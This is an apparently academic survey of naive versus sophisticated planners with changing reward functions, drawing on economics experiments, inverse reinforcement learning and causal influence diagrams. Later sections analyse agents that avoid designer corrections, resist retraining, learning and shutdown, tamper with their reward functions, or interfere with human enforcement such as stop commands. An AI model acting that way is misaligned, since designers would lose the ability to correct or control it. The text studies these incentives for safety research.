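Whether foresight helps can depend on how the outcome is valued. The next table compares the first self's valuation with a total that counts every period equally. The third row comes from *Sophisticated present bias*, a set of worked examples that includes a choice among films worth 6, 10 and 16. The last row assumes competing firms and the three-period consumer described above.

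| Example | First self: naive | First self: sophisticated | Total: naive | Total: sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films worth 3, 5, 8, 13 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Report costing 3, 5, 8, 13 | −6.5 | −2.5 | −13 | −5 |
| Films worth 6, 10, 16 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Three-period contract | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 1.63 |

The two measures agree in the first two rows, but in the last two, foresight benefits the first self and lowers the total.

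O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer the total. They imagine a period 0 in which the person has no decision to make and weighs all later periods equally. This standard has wide support among the selves when they differ only in a present bias, because each self gives extra weight to its own period and all the others disagree with it. But the total still gives each self's own period less weight than that self would. With hyperbolic discounting, the selves also disagree about how to weigh periods further in the future. Gottlieb and Zhang use the total in that case too, but do not claim that it is the only defensible measure.

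Another standard counts one outcome as better only if at least one self prefers it and no self objects. By this test, foresight helps in the prize game and hurts in the first film example. The test favors no single self, but it often cannot rank two outcomes. O'Donoghue and Rabin object that one self can block a change that nearly all the others want.

Both standards are hard to apply when the reward function itself changes. Two selves with opposite views about rocks share no long-run preference that an observer could appeal to. Adding up their valuations is not neutral, because the result depends on the scale of each reward function, as it does for the standard RL agent.

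The agent's choice may also determine which later self exists. In the earlier two-step example, the sophisticated planner's detour scores 9 by Θ and the naive planner's short path scores 0. By Θ′, the detour scores −1 and the short path scores 10. But a self with Θ′ exists only if the agent takes the short path, so the paths differ in which selves there are to judge them. The designers could judge both paths by the function they intended, but that would measure how well the agent serves them rather than how well off the agent is. If Θ′ were the intended function and Θ a mistake, foresight would lower the agent's score by 11 on the designers' measure.

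## Can an observer tell which planner it is watching?

A naive planner typically makes plans and then abandons them, and it may pay for things it never uses, such as a gym membership. A sophisticated planner avoids situations that would tempt it or change its goals, even if it must give something up to do so, and it may pay to restrict its own later choices. These signs appear only when the agent's present and later preferences conflict, and sometimes they don't appear even then.

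The two planners often act alike, as the earlier example of the hungry walker shows. The walker's five-step route to a café passes a doughnut shop. Suppose a six-step detour avoids the shop, and the walker must choose a route at the start. The planners' behaviour then depends on how much the café meal is worth.

| Worth of the meal | Naive walker | Sophisticated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | Goes for a doughnut | Goes for a doughnut |
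| 15 to 17.5 | Sets out for the café, gives in at the shop | Goes for a doughnut |
| 17.5 to 30 | Sets out for the café, gives in at the shop | Takes the detour to the café |
| Above 30 | Walks past the shop to the café | Walks past the shop to the café |

As before, the walker discounts hyperbolically and values the doughnut at 2.5 at the start and 10 at the shop door. At the start, the meal counts for a sixth of its worth by the direct route and a seventh by the detour, so it must be worth more than 15 to beat the doughnut by the direct route and more than 17.5 by the detour. At the shop door it counts for a third, so the walker can resist the doughnut only if the meal is worth more than 30. When the meal is worth between 15 and 17.5, the two walkers take the same steps with different intentions.

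### Other reasons to change plans or buy commitments

Asking people about their plans in advance makes a change of plan visible, but the change doesn't prove that their preferences are inconsistent. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth chose one when they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent preferences could produce this pattern.

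Suppose a person is choosing a snack in advance. There is a 20% chance that they will have overeaten on the day, in which case they will prefer the healthy snack by 5 units. Otherwise they will prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit. The healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, so they choose it. On the day, there is an 80% chance that they will want to switch, simply because they now know how hungry they are.

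In another of their examples, people plan to do half of a job in the first of two periods but on average do 45% of it then. The same data are consistent with a present-bias factor anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what people learned in the meantime and how quickly the work becomes tiring. A factor below 1 means present bias, and a factor above 1 means the opposite. The estimate is more reliable if researchers can measure choices against something whose value to the person stays the same, such as money in the distant future.

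Paying for commitment is also weaker evidence of sophistication than it seems. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports a gym experiment that offered commitment contracts to 1,248 people. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, which is hard to explain as an attempt to control laziness. Making people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, possibly because people who expect to miss visits also expect to pay the penalty.

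### Inferring preferences from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and type of planning from its route through a small gridworld. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store, one closer to the start and the other beside the shortest path to the café. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at close range even if the café is better overall.

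The naive agent, Alice, takes the shortest path towards the café but turns into the second doughnut store. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to the closer store, so her route suggests a change of plan. The sophisticated agent, Beth, has similar preferences but reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second store. Without that route, Beth would either go straight to the closer store or, if she valued the café enough, walk past the second one.

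The program allows for some randomness. It assumes that an agent chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}[a]}$, where $\mathrm{EU}[a]$ is the action's expected value to the agent. If $\alpha$ is 0, the agent acts at random, and if $\alpha$ is very large, it almost always takes the best action. The program then considers many possible agents $\theta$, each with its own rewards, beliefs, discounting strength, noise level and type of planning. It rates each one by Bayes' rule:

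$$P(\theta \mid \text{route}) \propto P(\text{route} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The program infers from Alice's route that she is either naive or very erratic. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not have known, her route could also mean that she was heading for noodles and settled for the café.

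The program can also infer that an agent prefers the option it chooses less often. Given two trips that end at a doughnut store and one that follows Beth's route to the café, it assigns a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A version that assumes the agent is time-consistent infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements in three experiments:

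- **Known preferences.** They told 120 people that the agent knew the map and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants gave their highest ratings to the explanation that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.
- **Unknown preferences.** Without this background, 31 people wrote explanations of Alice's route and 40 of Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also rated these explanations higher. Planning of either type leads to these routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.
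- **Three trips.** Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café.

The last figure, 54%, is close to the program's 0.59, but it is a share of people rather than a degree of confidence. With only 50 people, it is also hard to distinguish from an even split. An inference can match people's judgments and still be wrong, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

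### What unlimited data cannot settle

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate asked how much an observer could learn about the reward function from unlimited data. They assume finitely many states and actions, and episodes with a fixed maximum length. The observer knows how actions affect the world, how the agent discounts, how noisy its choices are and which type of planner it is, but not the reward function.

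The agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value that the planner, whether naive or sophisticated, gives to taking $a$ in $s$. Skalse and Abate's sophisticated planner uses the equal-probability rule for ties described earlier and does not account for the noise in its own later choices, whereas Evans and colleagues' sophisticated planner does.

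An agent that always took the best action would show an observer only which action that was. Noise in the agent's choices helps the observer, because the relative frequencies of two actions show how much better one is than the other. But adding the same number $\Phi(s)$ to the value of every action in a state leaves these frequencies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that, for both planners, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when their $Q$ values differ in this way. They also prove that some reward function produces this difference for every choice of $\Phi$, so the observer is left with one unknown number per state.

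The missing numbers aren't needed to predict the same agent in the same environment, but they may be needed to help it. Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically, and a helper wants to know what they would choose if they discounted by a constant factor of 0.9 per step. The illustration below gives two possible reward functions for a choice between acting now and waiting two steps.

| Possible rewards | Hyperbolic values | Values at 0.9 per step | Best choice at 0.9 |
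|---|---|---|---|
| 0 now, or 3 after two steps | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2.43 | Wait |
| −2 now, or −3 after two steps | −2 and −1 | −2 and −2.43 | Act now |

Under hyperbolic discounting, waiting is better by 1 in both rows, so the person waits equally often. The helper cannot tell from these choices which advice to give, however many times it observes them.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost every environment if the two ways of discounting give different weights to the next step. The only requirement is that the agent can affect its chance of reaching at least one state before the episode ends. If the weights differ only for later steps, the problem still arises in some environments.

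These theorems show that a misleading reward function always exists, but an observer may have good reason to reject it as implausible, for example because it gives a large reward for walking through one particular square. Watching the agent in several environments may also help. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that uses this approach for agents with exponential discounting.

If the reward function could be anything, behaviour in a single environment cannot reveal whether an agent plans naively or with sophistication. This is implied by a proof by Skalse and Abate, although they assume that the observer knows the type of planner. The argument applies to any noisy behaviour that depends only on the current state and gives every action some chance of being chosen. An observer can work backwards from the last decision, choosing rewards that give each action the value needed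 to match its frequency. This works for both types of planner, so either could produce the behaviour.

Someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising may be a naive planner who expected to work out, or a sophisticated one who enjoys being a member. Evans and colleagues' program can distinguish the two kinds of planner because it attaches rewards to restaurants rather than to particular routes.

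An experimenter who can change the agent's surroundings can learn more. In the earlier two-step example, the short path switches the agent's reward function and the detour does not. Suppose the agent takes the detour at first, but takes the short path after the experimenter disconnects the switch. A preference for the detour would not explain this change, and a naive planner would take the short path both times.

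A standard RL agent might also avoid the switch if the new reward function would give less reward than the old one. To tell the two agents apart, the experimenter could raise the rewards under the new function. With high enough rewards, the standard agent would accept the switch, while the sophisticated planner would still avoid it. This test could still mislead if the agent's reward function penalized contact with the switch itself.

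### Do people foresee their own changes of preference?

Experimenters can ask people to predict their later choices and then compare the predictions with what they actually choose. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted how much work they would choose when the time came.

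Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives an estimated present-bias factor $\beta$ of 0.83. They understood at most 24% of this bias, so in the model of partial naivety described earlier, they believed their later factor $\hat\beta$ would be at least about 0.96, close to the fully naive value of 1. Strack and Taubinsky think this design plausibly avoids the problem with changes of plan, because it measures the work against money paid later.

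The participants also wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when Augenblick and Rabin asked them just after they had worked rather than before. People seem to judge future work partly by how tired they are now, so they can mispredict their preferences even without a present bias.

Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, found a similar present bias, with $\beta$ at 0.82. Participants expected other people to be present-biased too, with a factor of 0.87, but behaved as if they themselves would not be, with a factor of 1.03.

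A more recent experiment found greater self-knowledge. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) ran a three-day online study and paid everyone on the third day, which let them separate reluctance to work from impatience for money. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted a gap of 10%. The estimates for work were 0.70–0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.80–0.88 for $\hat\beta$, so people foresaw more than half of their bias. They showed little present bias for money on average.

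Cerrone and colleagues suggest that predicting one day ahead may be easier than predicting a week ahead, as Augenblick and Rabin's participants had to do. The estimates are also imprecise. The main analysis covers 80 people, and the difference between $\beta$ and $\hat\beta$ is not statistically significant. In the models that treat work and money separately, $\hat\beta$ for work is not significantly different from 1 either, so these models cannot rule out full sophistication or full naivety.

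### Why economists assumed sophistication

Economists who applied these ideas to saving still usually assumed full sophistication. Tyson argues that they did so largely by convention, and that the assumption became standard practice "simply by being described as such". In an influential 1997 paper, David Laibson called it standard practice to model a consumer as a series of selves playing a game, and cited Pollak, Peleg and Yaari, and Goldman. But those authors were correcting Strotz's theory of the sophisticated planner and did not ask whether it described real savers.

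As evidence, Laibson noted that people keep much of their wealth in houses, pensions and other assets that are hard to sell, which would make sense if they wanted to stop their later selves from spending it. Tyson replies that people have other reasons to buy a house. Pension schemes with tax breaks or employer contributions may also exist because governments and employers want people to save, rather than because savers want to bind themselves.

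Tyson contrasts a 1984 lecture by Thomas Schelling, about people who deliberately restrict their later choices, with a 1991 lecture by George Akerlof, about people who fail to foresee that their preferences will change. In his view, the lectures are enough to show that neither naivety nor sophistication is universal, and a satisfactory account of human decisions will probably combine the two.

The choice of model affects what an economist concludes about people's preferences. In the doughnut example, an economist who assumes the walker is sophisticated would infer from a visit to the shop that the walker values the café meal at 17.5 at most. A naive walker who makes the same visit might value the meal at almost 30.

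## What does each planner want to do with its own reward function?

A standard RL agent that can alter its own reward function can gain by replacing it with one that gives more reward. A sophisticated planner usually does better by protecting the function it has, while a naive planner sees no benefit in either replacing or protecting its function. Everitt and Hutter derive these results from causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards that show the paths through which an action can affect a reward.

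### How to read an incentive off a diagram

In these diagrams, squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for the quantities the agent tries to maximize. A solid arrow means one item directly affects another. A dotted arrow leads into a decision and shows what the agent knows when it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that recommends posts and tries to maximize clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, so the program may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. Designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. The posts might still change the user's opinions, but this would not increase the program's reward.

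The formal test looks at one variable $X$ at a time. Suppose the agent follows its best policy $\pi^*$, but $X$ takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other action $d$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if this substitution changes its expected total utility $U$, given what it has observed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

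In the earlier two-step example, the sophisticated planner gives up 1 unit of reward to take a detour that keeps its reward function, for a total of 9. If it took the detour but still ended up with the short path's function, its later self would do the wrong task and the total would be −1. The sophisticated planner therefore has an incentive to control its reward function. The naive planner takes the short path and expects 10. It would still expect 10 if the short path left its reward function unchanged, so it has no such incentive.

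Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Here, "allows" means that some choice of probabilities and rewards creates the incentive, though those in a particular problem may not. A diagram can therefore be used to rule out an incentive, but not to establish that one is present or how strong it is.

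An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an incentive depends on whether controlling something would make a difference to an optimal policy. The two have the same graphical criteria.

### The path through the next self

The theorem covers a single decision, but an agent with a changing reward function makes many. Everitt, Carey and colleagues mention a standard solution, which is to fill in a policy for each later decision in advance. The two planners fill in different policies.

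In a three-step episode, the action $A_1$ affects the next state $S_2$ and the next reward parameter $\Theta_2$. The action $A_2$ then affects the state $S_3$. The table shows how $A_1$ can affect the agent's objective through $\Theta_2$.

| Agent | Path through $\Theta_2$ | Possible incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL agent | $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R(S_2; \Theta_2)$ | Install a function that gives more reward |
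| Sophisticated planner | $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R(S_3; \Theta_1)$ | Keep the present function |
| Naive planner | None | None |

The standard agent's path is short because $\Theta_2$ directly determines how much reward it receives.

The sophisticated planner scores every state with $\Theta_1$, so a new function $\Theta_2$ that gives higher rewards does not by itself raise the planner's total. But $\Theta_2$ determines what the next self will do. In the gridworld, stepping on the rock parameter's tile changes the next self's reward function. The next self may then push a rock out of the goal area, and the planner scores that result with $\Theta_1$. The planner can prevent the change by staying off the tile.

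The naive planner's diagram has no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, because the planner assumes that it will choose $A_2$ to suit $\Theta_1$. Without that arrow, $\Theta_2$ affects nothing that $\Theta_1$ rewards. In reality, $\Theta_2$ does affect $A_2$, so Everitt and Hutter draw two diagrams for this agent, one of the world and one of the objective it optimizes. Only the second determines what the agent tries to do.

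In some problems, the diagram contains a path but the planner has no incentive to tamper with its reward function. Suppose the only available change would double every reward. The sophisticated planner would be indifferent to the change because its next self would make the same choices either way. The standard agent would welcome the change if it expected positive rewards. But even it has nothing to gain from tampering if its function already gives the highest possible reward in every state.

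### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The sophisticated planner's path matches an older argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to preserve its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, so an agent that judges the future by its present goal should guard that goal carefully. In a later example, a chess robot resists having checkers added to its utility function because it would then play less chess.

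The argument has three premises: the agent judges the future by its present goal, its later goal will determine its later actions, and those actions will affect how well it achieves the present goal. All three can be true of a naive planner, but the argument works only if the agent also takes the second premise into account when it plans, which a naive planner doesn't do.

Omohundro requires the system to have some ability to model the future effects of its actions, but a naive planner can have this ability too. His argument also needs the premise that the agent is a sophisticated planner, and greater intelligence alone doesn't make it one.

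A naive planner sees no benefit in becoming sophisticated. The new planning method would affect only its later choices, and it already assumes that those will suit its present goal. This counts against Omohundro's argument that self-improving systems will eliminate their irrationalities because other agents could exploit them. Others can exploit naive planners, as the earlier contract example showed, and outside pressure could still favour sophisticated planners, for example if naive ones lost their resources or their designers replaced them.

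Preserving a reward function is also only a means to an end. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives cases in which a system would accept new goals. A defeated military system may accept a modification that keeps some of its original goals rather than be destroyed, and a very poor system may agree to promote a marketer's products for payment. A sophisticated planner would likewise accept a new reward function if that served its present goal better.

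### Three assumptions

The result for the naive planner depends on three assumptions about the reward function:

- **It is private.** $\Theta_2$ affects the rest of the world only through the agent's own actions.
- **It is uninformative.** Seeing $\Theta_2$ tells the agent nothing useful about the world that it doesn't already know.
- **It scores states only.** The present function gives no reward or penalty for which function is in force later.

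Privacy fails in the case mentioned earlier, where other parties read an agent's code and deal only with agents that have the right goals. Even a naive planner that wants the deal then has a reason to install those goals, because they affect what the other parties do. Omohundro mentions a similar exception to goal preservation, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent may add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. Privacy also fails in another of his exceptions, where an agent whose utility function takes up a lot of storage may delete parts that it expects never to use.

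The reward function can be informative. For example, a user who knows where a diamond is hidden might send an update that rewards the agent for going to that square. A naive planner that already values diamonds could learn the location from the update, so it would have a reason to obtain it, even though it plans to keep optimizing its current reward function.

The last assumption fails for a goal that refers to itself. Omohundro's example is an agent whose goal is for its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible. This agent would do best to rewrite that function. More practically, a designer might add a penalty for any change to the reward function. Even a naive planner would then protect its function, because the change itself would reduce its reward.

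The result for the naive planner is that no path exists. It needs all three assumptions, because a path opens if any one of them fails. If the reward function isn't private, an arrow runs from $\Theta_2$ to $S_3$. If it scores more than states, an arrow runs from $\Theta_2$ to the score given by today's function. If it is informative, the dotted arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ returns, because the agent could make a better choice by looking at $\Theta_2$.

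The result for the sophisticated planner holds only if the reward function is private and scores only states. Otherwise, the agent might have a stronger reason to change its function than to keep it. An informative function adds no new path to this planner's diagram, which already contains the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, but the information might make some changes more attractive. The standard agent's path to reward doesn't depend on any of the three assumptions.

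### What happens in the gridworld

The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper describes how each agent behaves in the gridworld where the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and a visit to the user corrects it. The standard RL agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. The sophisticated planner avoids the user and gathers rocks. The naive planner crosses the user's tile, receives the corrected reward function and gathers diamonds.

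The naive planner thus does what its designers want, but only partly because of how it plans. It has no reason to avoid or visit the user. In the revision's layout, the user's tile is directly below the agent's starting square and a wall is to the agent's right, so the path down crosses the user's tile.

A simplified version shows how much depends on the user's position. Suppose the agent has time to deliver either one rock or one diamond. The initial function gives +1 per step for a rock in the goal area and −1 for a diamond, and the corrected function reverses these values. If the agent takes the fastest route, the object spends ten steps in the goal area. A detour to avoid or visit the user reduces this to eight.

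If the user stands on the fastest route, the naive planner expects a reward of 10 for going straight on and 8 for going round, so it goes straight on. It meets the user, who corrects its reward function, and it then delivers the diamond. The sophisticated planner predicts that its corrected self would deliver the diamond, which the initial function scores at −10, so it goes round and delivers the rock for 8. The next table gives the results for other user positions, scored by the designers' intended reward function.

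| Position of the user | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|
| On the only fastest route | Diamond, +10 | Rock, −8 |
| On one of two equally fast routes | Diamond, +10, or rock, −10 | Rock, −10 |
| Off the fastest route | Rock, −10 | Rock, −10 |

When the user is off the route, the two planners behave identically and neither gets the correction. The naive planner could have visited the user by taking two extra steps, but it calculated that it would gain nothing by doing so. When two routes are equally fast, the result depends on how the naive planner breaks the tie.

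The planners differ most when no route avoids the user. The naive planner delivers the diamond, while the sophisticated planner stays where it is because the initial reward function assigns 0 to doing nothing and −10 to delivering the diamond.

So the gridworld result shows that naive planners will not take extra steps to avoid correction, but not that they seek it. Their not avoiding correction is useful mainly if the user can reach the agent. A user who could send the new reward function by radio would not have to stand on the agent's route.

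### The theorems of 2016

Three years before the diagrams, Everitt and colleagues proved similar results in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function, or the whole policy, that it will use at the next step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts geometrically by a factor $\gamma$. They assume "modification independence", meaning that neither the agent's utility function nor its predictions about the world depend on which modifications it has made. These conditions are close to the later assumptions that the reward function scores states only and is private.

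| Agent in the 2016 paper | Present name | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Standard RL agent | Seeks it | Cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | Naive planner | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Sophisticated planner | Avoids harmful changes | Resists changes by its designers |

The theorem on hedonistic agents says that it is optimal for them to install a function that returns 1 whatever happens. The agent then expects

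$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the highest total possible. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the total is 10. This is a stronger result than the diagram gives, because the model guarantees that the generous function is available and free.

The theorem on ignorant agents concerns two policies that take the same actions in the world but install different successors. The agent gives both policies the same value, because it predicts the future as if its present policy would continue. It may therefore install a good successor, a useless one or none. One possible successor is a sophisticated planner, so a naive planner could become sophisticated by chance, though it has no reason to.

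The theorem on realistic agents says that their modifications do no harm by the original utility function. Let $\pi_1$ be an optimal initial policy, $\pi_t$ the policy in use at step $t$, and $h$ the history up to that step. Then

$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

where $Q_1$ is the value of an action by the original utility function, given the agent's real later behaviour. The proof works forward from the first step:

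1. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to step $t$ and is considering a successor that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some possible observation.
2. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so installing this successor lowers the expected value.
3. Keeping $\pi_1$ costs nothing and gives a higher value, so an optimal agent does not install the successor.

The theorem allows harmless changes, such as a faster program that makes the same choices. It also covers only histories that the agent reaches, so a new chess program might play badly in positions that never arise. A realistic chess agent would not replace its goal with a constant 1, but the theorem does not rule out tampering with the program that displays the board, which would feed false information to the agent's unchanged utility function.

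In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) had already proved that a self-modifying agent will not change its utility function. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the second condition and show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes however it breaks ties. They also point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents. A naive planner never expects a modification to improve anything, so it would also leave itself unchanged if it required a strict improvement.

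Such a rule protects a naive planner only when the planner can choose its reward function separately from its other actions, as in the 2016 model. In the two-step example, taking the easier path also changes the reward function, so the rule would not stop the naive planner from taking that path.

The free choice of successor also affects the sophisticated planner. In the 2016 model, it can always keep its utility function without giving anything up, so it never has to weigh preservation against anything else. In the two-step example, it has to give something up by taking a detour to preserve its reward function.

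### Planners that make small mistakes

The theorem on realistic agents assumes perfect optimization. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose choices can fall short of the best available value by up to $\epsilon$. They prove that after possible self-modifications, the expected loss from step $t$ onwards can be as large as about

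$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, the agent weights a loss at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, so an agent that tolerates a small error now may install a successor that makes a much larger error later. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit on the loss is about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the maximum of 10 at step 67. An agent that makes errors of the same size but cannot modify itself stays within 0.01 of the best value throughout.

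Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. If an agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, its loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. The agent keeps its slightly wrong function and doesn't drift further from the right one. Tětek and colleagues find similar fixed limits on the loss of agents with inaccurate beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor.

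These are worst cases, and an imperfect agent may do much better. The model also has no user who could correct the agent. But the results show that a sophisticated planner, despite its foresight and its wish to preserve its goals, can still lose them if it evaluates its successors inaccurately.

### When the agent's predictive model changes

The two planners also differ over changes to the agent's predictive model, the part that estimates the state of the world and predicts what will happen next. This matters if the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input. Everitt and Hutter discuss such functions, an idea they credit to Hibbard, as a way to stop an agent from getting reward from false observations. An agent that glues a picture of a diamond to its camera knows that the diamond isn't there, so it gets no reward.

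Different models may represent the same belief in different ways. Suppose a model represents a 90% chance that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function returns the first number. After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then return 0.1 instead of 0.9, even though the world hasn't changed. The agent could now get more reward by pushing the diamond out of the goal area, whereas before the training it got more by keeping the diamond in.

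For a sophisticated planner, the path has the same form as before. Today's action affects the next predictive model, which affects the next self's action, which changes the world. The planner scores the result with today's model and reward function, so it may try to prevent the new training. It could also accept the new model and have someone adjust the reward function to match, so that it loses the second amount instead of the first.

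A naive planner assumes that its later selves will act on its current model. It therefore has no incentive to influence the next model, provided that the reward function stays fixed, the model is private, and the planner assumes its later selves will not use the new model to learn about the world. Under these conditions, its designers can retrain the model without resistance, but they have to make sure themselves that the reward function still interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

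Hibbard asks a related question, which is how an agent that never chooses to modify itself can still improve its predictions. In Hibbard's framework, the agent does so as part of its normal learning, by testing its old and new predictive models against past observations. It has to use past observations because, if it judged the new model by looking forward with the old one, any disagreement would count as an error by the new model.

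## How does each planner respond to corrections, accidents and bribes?

An agent's reward function may change because its designers correct a mistake in it, because of an accident, or because someone bribes the agent to accept a new one. Neither planner distinguishes between these causes. The naive planner ignores every change to its reward function when it plans. The sophisticated planner considers only what its later self would do, whatever caused the change.

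### The price of keeping a reward function

In the earlier two-step example, the reward function Θ gives 10 for task A and 0 for task B. The short path switches the agent to Θ′, under which it will do B, while the detour keeps Θ. In this version, the detour carries a penalty of $c$, and the agent cannot install a third function.

| Planner | Value of the short path | Value of the detour | Takes the detour if |
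|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 0 | 10 − c | c is below 10 |
| Naive | 10 | 10 − c | c is below 0 |

The sophisticated planner will therefore pay anything up to 10 to keep its function, and the naive planner will pay nothing. In general, the sophisticated planner's price is

$$\text{price} = V_\Theta(\text{keep } \Theta) - V_\Theta(\text{switch})$$

where $V_\Theta$ is the total reward as Θ counts it, given what the later selves will actually do. If the new function merely doubled Θ, the later self would still do A and the price would be 0. If it led the later self to do something that Θ scores at −10, the price would be 20. The naive planner's price is always 0 because it expects the same later actions either way.

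By the same figures, the sophisticated planner would need a payment of more than 10 to give up Θ, while the naive planner would accept any positive amount, as long as the payment is something that Θ rewards.

### Corrections

If Θ was a mistake and Θ′ is the designers' correction, the naive planner behaves better because it takes the short path, receives Θ′ and does B. The sophisticated planner may waste almost 10 units to avoid the correction and then do the wrong task.

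Everitt and colleagues point out that a sophisticated planner may also resist learning. If its utility function changes as it learns, it has an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any rule that makes it explore, since trying uncertain actions usually lowers its expected utility.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has an incentive to modify any human enforcement process that stands between it and its goal. This can be true of a naive planner if the process doesn't work through its reward function. For example, a naive planner that values rocks has a reason to stop a user from carrying rocks out of the goal area or cutting its power, since either would leave it with fewer rocks. To benefit from its naivety, designers must send corrections as new reward functions. A stop command could install a function that rewards standing still.

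Designers can also bribe a naive planner to visit the user and be corrected. In the simplified gridworld of the previous section, when the user is off the fastest route, the agent can deliver a rock directly for a reward of 10 or visit the user first. The naive planner expects a reward of 8 if it makes the visit, so any bribe above 2 will persuade it. The sophisticated planner predicts that its corrected self would deliver a diamond, which is worth −8 under the initial reward function, so it would need a bribe above 18.

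### Accidents

In Everitt and Hutter's 2019 gridworld, the initial reward function is correct, so the tiles that flip its parameters are hazards. The naive planner doesn't seek out these tiles, but it will cross one if the shortest path goes over it.

Suppose the agent can deliver the diamond with 20 steps left if it crosses the diamond tile, or with 19 left if it goes round. The naive planner crosses because 20 is more than 19. The tile then changes the value of a diamond from +1 to −1, so the agent doesn't deliver it, and the designers get 0 when they could have had 19. The sophisticated planner foresees the change and goes round. This is a strong argument for sophisticated planning in a machine that its designers can't easily reach, such as a space probe.

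Everitt and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. But they measured performance by the initial utility function and assumed that it captured what the designers wanted. Under that assumption, no correction can improve on the initial function, so only protection against accidents matters. In the 2021 gridworld, the initial function is wrong, and the naive planner does better.

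Sophisticated planning also makes harmful changes to the reward function harder to undo, although it makes them rarer. The planner protects whatever function it has now, so if an unforeseen hardware fault changes that function, the planner will protect the faulty one from repair. A naive planner with the same fault would let its designers fix it.

### Bribes

Suppose a stranger offers a diamond-collecting robot one diamond to accept a new reward function that rewards only obedience to the stranger. A naive planner sees an extra diamond and no loss, so it accepts, and the stranger gets all its later work for one diamond. A firm can exploit a naive consumer similarly, as the earlier contract example showed. A sophisticated planner would count as a loss all the diamonds it would no longer collect. It might also doubt the value of the payment, since its later self would have no reason to keep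 the diamond in the goal area.

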